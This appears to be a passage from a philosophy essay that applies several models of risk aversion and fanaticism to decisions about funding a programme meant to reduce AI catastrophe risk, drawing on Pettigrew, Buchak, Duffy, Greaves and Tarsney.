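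Someone who caps value at eight billion lives would stop after the seventh improvement, when the rescue could already save everyone alive. Stopping there is reasonable if there is nobody else to save, and seems strange only if the additional lives would be real and just as good. The judgment therefore depends again on whether future people count.

### The case for being reckless

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which others call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), the best-known defence, argues among other things that if people reject fanaticism, their choices may have to be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences, much as the timid person's are near her threshold. Beckstead and Thomas add that our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable, because nobody can picture numbers like 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ and anyone who met the devil would suspect a trick.

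A fanatic has to be willing to give up *any* amount for even a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Some writers defend recklessness by comparing it to wearing a seat belt, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, so it is a much weaker commitment.

Recklessness also has strange results in theory. A reckless person who has played one St Petersburg game would trade her winnings, however large, for a chance to play a second, identical game. This trade violates a very plausible principle, and Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has to give up at least one principle of this kind. They also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.

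For enhancement, recklessness would make the sign of Δ decisive and its size almost irrelevant in comparisons with ordinary goods. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, the couple's share in case 2, one in 310 million, is worth about 3 × 10¹⁵ lives, more than any other reason they could have for or against having the child. In case 3 their share is minus one in 20 billion, a loss of 5 × 10¹³ lives.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, does not choose among the three options. It treats decision theory as a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can do without when it gives bad results, as they did for most of history. This is a reasonable response to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life, but it helps the funder less, because eight billion lives and a one-in-2-million chance are not obviously outside the range where the tool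 works.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the funder can't settle the matter by giving each rule some weight, because anyone who handles uncertainty about rules by expected utility, and gives any credence to recklessness, must end up reckless. If she is 99 per cent sure that value stops at eight billion lives, that view contributes about 2,500 lives to the average. The remaining 1 per cent, on which all 10²⁴ future lives count, contributes about 3 × 10¹⁵. To keep her ceiling, she has to be certain of it or choose between rules without averaging them.

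## Applying rules that are averse to risk

Two kinds of risk aversion lead to opposite decisions in case 2. Outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to the worse ways the world could turn out. It favours the programme, because rejecting it leaves the world with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. It favours rejecting the programme, which will almost certainly achieve nothing and could cause a catastrophe.

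### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known rule for outcome risk aversion, called risk-weighted expected utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected number, 50, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first because she cares more about what happens if things go badly. Diminishing value can't explain her choice, since each new species pleases her equally.

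To apply Buchak's rule, Sheila starts with the worst result, since she is sure to get at least that. She then adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability *p* of doing at least that well. Someone who maximises expected value uses *p* itself as the weight. Buchak allows any function *r*(*p*) that rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does, and a cautious person's function gives small chances a weight below *p*. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance gets a weight of a quarter, so Sheila values the risky reserve at 0 + (0.25 × 100) = 25 species and would prefer a guaranteed 26.

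Now let a good future be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. In case 2 the programme raises the chance of a good future from 0.9 to 0.90032. With the same weights, the gain is

0.90032² − 0.9² ≈ 0.00058.

The expected gain is only 0.00032, so a risk-averse government should value the programme, as a kind of insurance, about 1.8 times as highly as a risk-neutral government should.

The effect reverses when *p*, the chance of a good future, starts below 0.5. A small increase in *p* raises *p*² by about 2*p* times as much, so the gain counts for more than its expected value only if *p* is above 0.5. In case 1, where the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.525, the weighting makes almost no difference. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, who might put the chance of a good future at 5 per cent, the same increase of 0.00032 is worth only about 0.00003. Catastrophe is then the likely outcome, so the programme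 is more like a lottery ticket than insurance. Pettigrew reports that Buchak drew a similar distinction in a 2019 lecture, arguing that we should prefer averting extinction to improving people's health today, but prefer improving health today to raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future.

The pessimist's low valuation applies only when the alternative is a certain benefit. If the money would otherwise pay for something that is useful only if there is no catastrophe, such as a medicine that will be ready in 2080, a cautious person must also value that benefit less. A benefit of size *s* in good futures is worth *p* × *s* in expectation and *p*² × *s* under this rule, while the programme's value changes from Δ to about 2*p*Δ. The programme therefore becomes twice as valuable relative to the medicine, whatever *p* is. Outcome risk aversion gives a pessimist a reason to choose bed nets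 this year over the programme, but not to choose investments whose benefits arrive late in the century.

### When some futures are worse than extinction

Pettigrew shows that the same rule can favour human extinction. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a fund that works for a long and happy future, or give to a foundation that works for a peaceful end to humanity. The table gives his illustrative numbers, with one year of extraordinarily happy human life as the unit of value.

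| Future | Value | Probability now | Change from the happy-future gift, in ten-billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | about 99.9% | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 |

The gift slightly raises the chance of misery because people who try to secure a long and happy future may secure only a long one. It still raises expected value, since it adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst. But if the donor weights probabilities by *p*², a small change in the chance of the worst future counts about double, while a change in the chance of the best one counts for two millionths of its size. An increase in the chance of the worst future therefore counts about a million times as much as an equal increase in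 the chance of the best, and the donor should pay for the peaceful end. Pettigrew gets the same ranking when the weight is *p* raised to any power above 1.5. At a power of 1.5, Sheila would accept 35 species for certain in place of the even chance of 100, which is not extremely cautious.

Pettigrew considers several adjustments to the argument. For example, the happy-future gift could come out ahead again if art and science add value to a happy future and nothing comparable makes a miserable one worse. He suspects that people would make such adjustments mainly to avoid the conclusion. In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he expects many readers to conclude that one of the argument's moral assumptions must be wrong, but he remains agnostic himself.

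His argument applies to enhancement because an AI catastrophe can leave people alive. Clatterbuck (2024) warns in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that extinction may not be the worst case, and gives the example of a miserable life under an AI dictatorship. Suppose that such a future is worth −1, and that the programme in case 2 makes it slightly more likely while raising the chance of a good future by 0.00032. By expected value, the programme is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.00032 to the chance of the miserable future. Under the risk-averse weighting *p*², the limit falls only slightly, to about 0.00029, because the good future already has a 90 per cent chance and increases in that chance keep most of their weight.

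Pettigrew's result depends on putting nearly all the value in a future that has one chance in a million, so it applies much more strongly to advocates of enhancement who rely on the vast number of people who might live after AI is made safe. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, lists 18 premises that may be needed for the claim that aligned AI would lead to an immense and secure future, and thinks a low credence in the whole set is reasonable. Under Pettigrew's rule, if that future had a 1 per cent chance, a gain in its probability would count for only a fiftieth of its size, while a rise in the chance of misery would count double. The programme would therefore have to add a hundred times as much probability to the immense future as to a future as bad as that one is good.

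### Whose attitude to risk should count

A government that runs the programme takes a risk on behalf of everyone, and people differ in how cautious they are. Pettigrew gives the example of eight roped climbers who agree about how good the summit would be and how bad an injury would be. Five would go on and three would turn back. The leader has to decide before she can consult them, and if she falls, they all fall. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could harm people, the views of the more cautious among them should get extra weight.

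Buchak goes further, holding that someone choosing for a stranger should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless she knows the stranger's own attitude. Pettigrew objects that this would forbid a risk even if there were only a one in a million chance that the stranger would refuse it. By contrast, Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that we should not be risk-averse in choices that affect other people's welfare, but should maximise their expected gain. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to sharing benefits and burdens among several people.

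This matters less for a government in case 2. If the only outcomes are a good future and a catastrophe, the programme is worth its expected value on Snowden's view, and up to 1.8 times as much under a more cautious rule like *p*². The government should support it either way, unless the money could do more elsewhere.

### Aversion to making no difference

Difference-making risk aversion applies the same kind of weighting to what the programme changes. In case 2 it averts a catastrophe with probability 0.0005, causes one with probability 0.00018, and otherwise changes nothing. If these results are worth 1, −1 and 0, the government starts with the worst result, −1. It then adds the weight for avoiding backfire and the weight for averting a catastrophe:

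−1 + 0.99982² + 0.0005² ≈ −0.00036.

The chance of helping shrinks from 0.0005 to 0.00000025, while the chance of backfire grows from 0.00018 to about 0.00036. A government that is averse to risk in this sense rejects the programme. It would also reject case 1, where the chance of helping shrinks from 3 per cent to 0.09 per cent and the chance of harm grows from 0.5 per cent to 1 per cent.

Smaller actors have even more reason to refuse. For someone who pays for a thousandth of the programme, the weighted harm is a thousand times smaller, but the weighted benefit is a million times smaller. Even with no risk of backfire, the funder in case 2 would value her one in 2 million chance of saving eight billion people at 0.002 lives, compared with 250 lives for the same $1 million spent on malaria.

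Squaring the probability is a severe form of caution, but a much milder form leads to the same conclusion. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy describes a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1 per cent, while someone who uses *p*² requires 10 per cent. Duffy found that a person who requires 3 per cent, and is averse to making no difference, should not give to any of the existential-risk projects in her model. Even less caution is enough to reject enhancement. If the weight is a power of *p*, anyone who requires more than about 1.6 per cent should reject the programme in case 2.

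### The case against caring about one's own difference

Greaves and colleagues argue that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to go better. They use a coin toss in which the agent can do nothing or take one of two actions. The table gives the total good in the world, with a value filled in for one of their variables.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
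| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Action A | 20 | 10 |
| Action B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world will contain 10 units of value if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Action A adds 10 either way, while action B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A person who is averse to making no difference, and who weights a probability *p* by *p*², values B at only a quarter of 21, so she chooses A. But B is better for the world. Both actions give an even chance of a total of 10, and otherwise B gives 21 where A gives 20. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. She would still choose A unless B added more than 40 on tails, because under B she would make no difference on heads.

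Their second objection involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can save two lives for certain while causing slight harm, or take an even chance of saving four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed, so if both men gamble, they are sure to save four lives between them and do no harm. But each is averse to the risk of saving nobody himself, so both choose the safe option, and together they save the same four lives but also cause the harm. Funders who back rival approaches to AI safety could make the same mistake if each avoided any approach that might turn out to be the wrong one.

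Sheila can face a similar problem. Pettigrew supposes that, after choosing her first reserve, she has to choose again between 49 certain species and a gamble that succeeds exactly when the first gamble fails. If she chooses the certain option both times, she sees 98 species, but taking both gambles would have guaranteed 100. If she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan them together and take both gambles. Knowing about each other doesn't help Rio and Renzo, as long as each counts only the lives he saves himself.

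The best defence of their attitude is that people reasonably want their lives to mean something. A donor who buys malaria nets can expect to have saved some children. One who funds enhancement will probably have given up the money for nothing, and may take little comfort in having made a good gamble. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains why the attitude is common, and they don't call it immoral. But they reply that most of these donors hoped to find meaning by being benevolent, and a donor who learns that her caution makes the world worse can hardly keep thinking it makes her benevolence more meaningful. This seems right for someone who aims to prevent a catastrophe, though it won't persuade someone who openly wants an achievement of her own. Clatterbuck, who helped to build Rethink Priorities' model of this kind of caution, once found such caution plausible and is now less drawn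 to it.

Another possible defence is that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Many moral theories include a duty not to do harm, and a funder who accepts such a duty could reasonably count the chance of backfire double. But this alone would not make her reject the programme in case 2, since 0.0005 − 0.00036 is still positive. The rejection depends on shrinking the chance of helping, and a duty not to do harm doesn't justify that.

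The rule's result also depends on which option counts as doing nothing. Suppose the programme is already running and a new government considers closing it. If continuing is the default, closing it has a 0.0005 chance of letting a catastrophe happen and a 0.00018 chance of preventing one. With *p*², closing it is worth about −0.001, so the government should keep the programme, even though the same rule would have ruled out starting it.

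### Unknown probabilities

All these calculations treat the probabilities as known, but many people dislike a bet more when its probabilities are unknown. This preference for options whose probabilities are better known is called ambiguity aversion. For example, if one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, people often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. While working on the value of preventing existential catastrophes, Clatterbuck saw how much the estimates depended on precise values for things that nobody could measure, and became more averse to ambiguity as a result.

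In one common model, a person calculates the value of an option under every set of probabilities she finds credible, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest results. The more she dislikes ambiguity, the more weight she gives to the lowest. Suppose a government keeps case 2's other values but can say only that the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 50 per cent and the chance of backfire in an otherwise safe future is between 0.005 and 0.25 per cent. It gives the lowest result three times the weight of the highest.

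| | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good future without the programme | 50% | 95% | 61.25% |
| Chance of a good future with it | 50.125% | 95.02% | 61.35% |
| Programme's Δ, in percentage points | −0.21 | +0.25 | −0.10 |

If the government cares about how the world turns out, it should run the programme, which raises the weighted chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points. But if it cares about the programme's own effect, it should refuse, because the weighted Δ is about −0.1 percentage points. The results differ because the two calculations give extra weight to different bad cases. For the world, the worst case is a high risk of catastrophe, which is where the programme does most good. For the programme's own effect, it is a fairly safe world that the programme makes more dangerous.

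Greaves and colleagues find that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes can also lead a group to do worse. Suppose two donors bet on the same draw from the unknown urn, one on red and the other on black. One of them is certain to win, and a win on this urn saves slightly more lives than a win on the known one. But each donor considers only her own bet, so both choose the known urn and save fewer people. Greaves and colleagues' coin-toss objection doesn't apply to this kind of aversion, since a person can have it and still choose the dominant option every time.

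Duffy compared several projects under all three kinds of caution. The table gives some of her rounded scores for existential-risk work whose effects last at least 10,000 years, under moderate or high degrees of caution. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, a score of 4 means at least 10,000, and a minus sign means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

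| Project | Expected value | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity in one's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative existential-risk work | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Safer existential-risk work | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The speculative project is less likely than the safer one to have any effect, and it is less clear that the effect would be good. Enhancement resembles the speculative project in both respects. The safer project keeps its value under ambiguity aversion because it is likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire. Duffy stresses that many of her inputs are guesses, so the changes of sign in her results are more informative than the magnitudes. Ambiguity aversion therefore gives a funder another reason to start with research on what enhanced people would do.

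### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that people who care about the total amount of value in the world have less freedom to be cautious than they think. He asks only that they never choose a stochastically dominated option, a requirement even very cautious people can accept. By itself, this requirement decides few choices. If a donor can add one unit of good for certain or take an even chance of adding three, neither option dominates, because the gamble has the higher expected value but the sure gift is more likely to add at least one unit.

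The comparison changes once she accounts for how little she knows about the rest of the world. Suppose the good that already exists could be anywhere within a range of a million units, and take any total as a target. The sure gift gets the world to the target if the shortfall would otherwise be at most one unit. The gamble does so half the time if the shortfall would be at most three. Shortfalls of one, two or three units are about equally likely, so the gamble is about one and a half times as likely to make the difference. If the probabilities thin out slowly enough at the ends of the range, the gamble is more likely to make the difference for every target. It then dominates the sure gift, and she should take it however cautious she is.

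The argument fails for minute chances. A one in a billion chance of a trillion units has an expected value of 1,000 units, but it raises the probability that the world passes a given target by at most one in a billion. A guaranteed gift of one unit raises that probability by about one in a million. The gamble therefore doesn't dominate, and the donor may refuse it, though Tarsney doesn't say that she must. How small a chance she may ignore depends on how uncertain she is about everything else, so Tarsney needs no fixed threshold of the kind Buffon and Condorcet proposed.

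For the funder in case 2, the alternative is again the $1 million malaria gift. Suppose her case for the programme relies only on the eight billion people now alive. Her share of the programme then dominates the malaria gift if her uncertainty about the rest of the world's value covers tens of billions of lives, with probabilities that fall slowly towards the extremes. Someone who counts animals, past generations or life on other planets could easily be that uncertain. If her case relies on 10²⁴ future lives instead, the possible loss from backfire is just as vast, so she may decline unless her uncertainty about everything else is also on that scale.

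Tarsney also assumes that the value of the rest of the world is independent of what the gift achieves. That may not be true here. If the funder doubts whether human lives are good on the whole, her doubt applies both to the people she might save and to everyone who has already lived.
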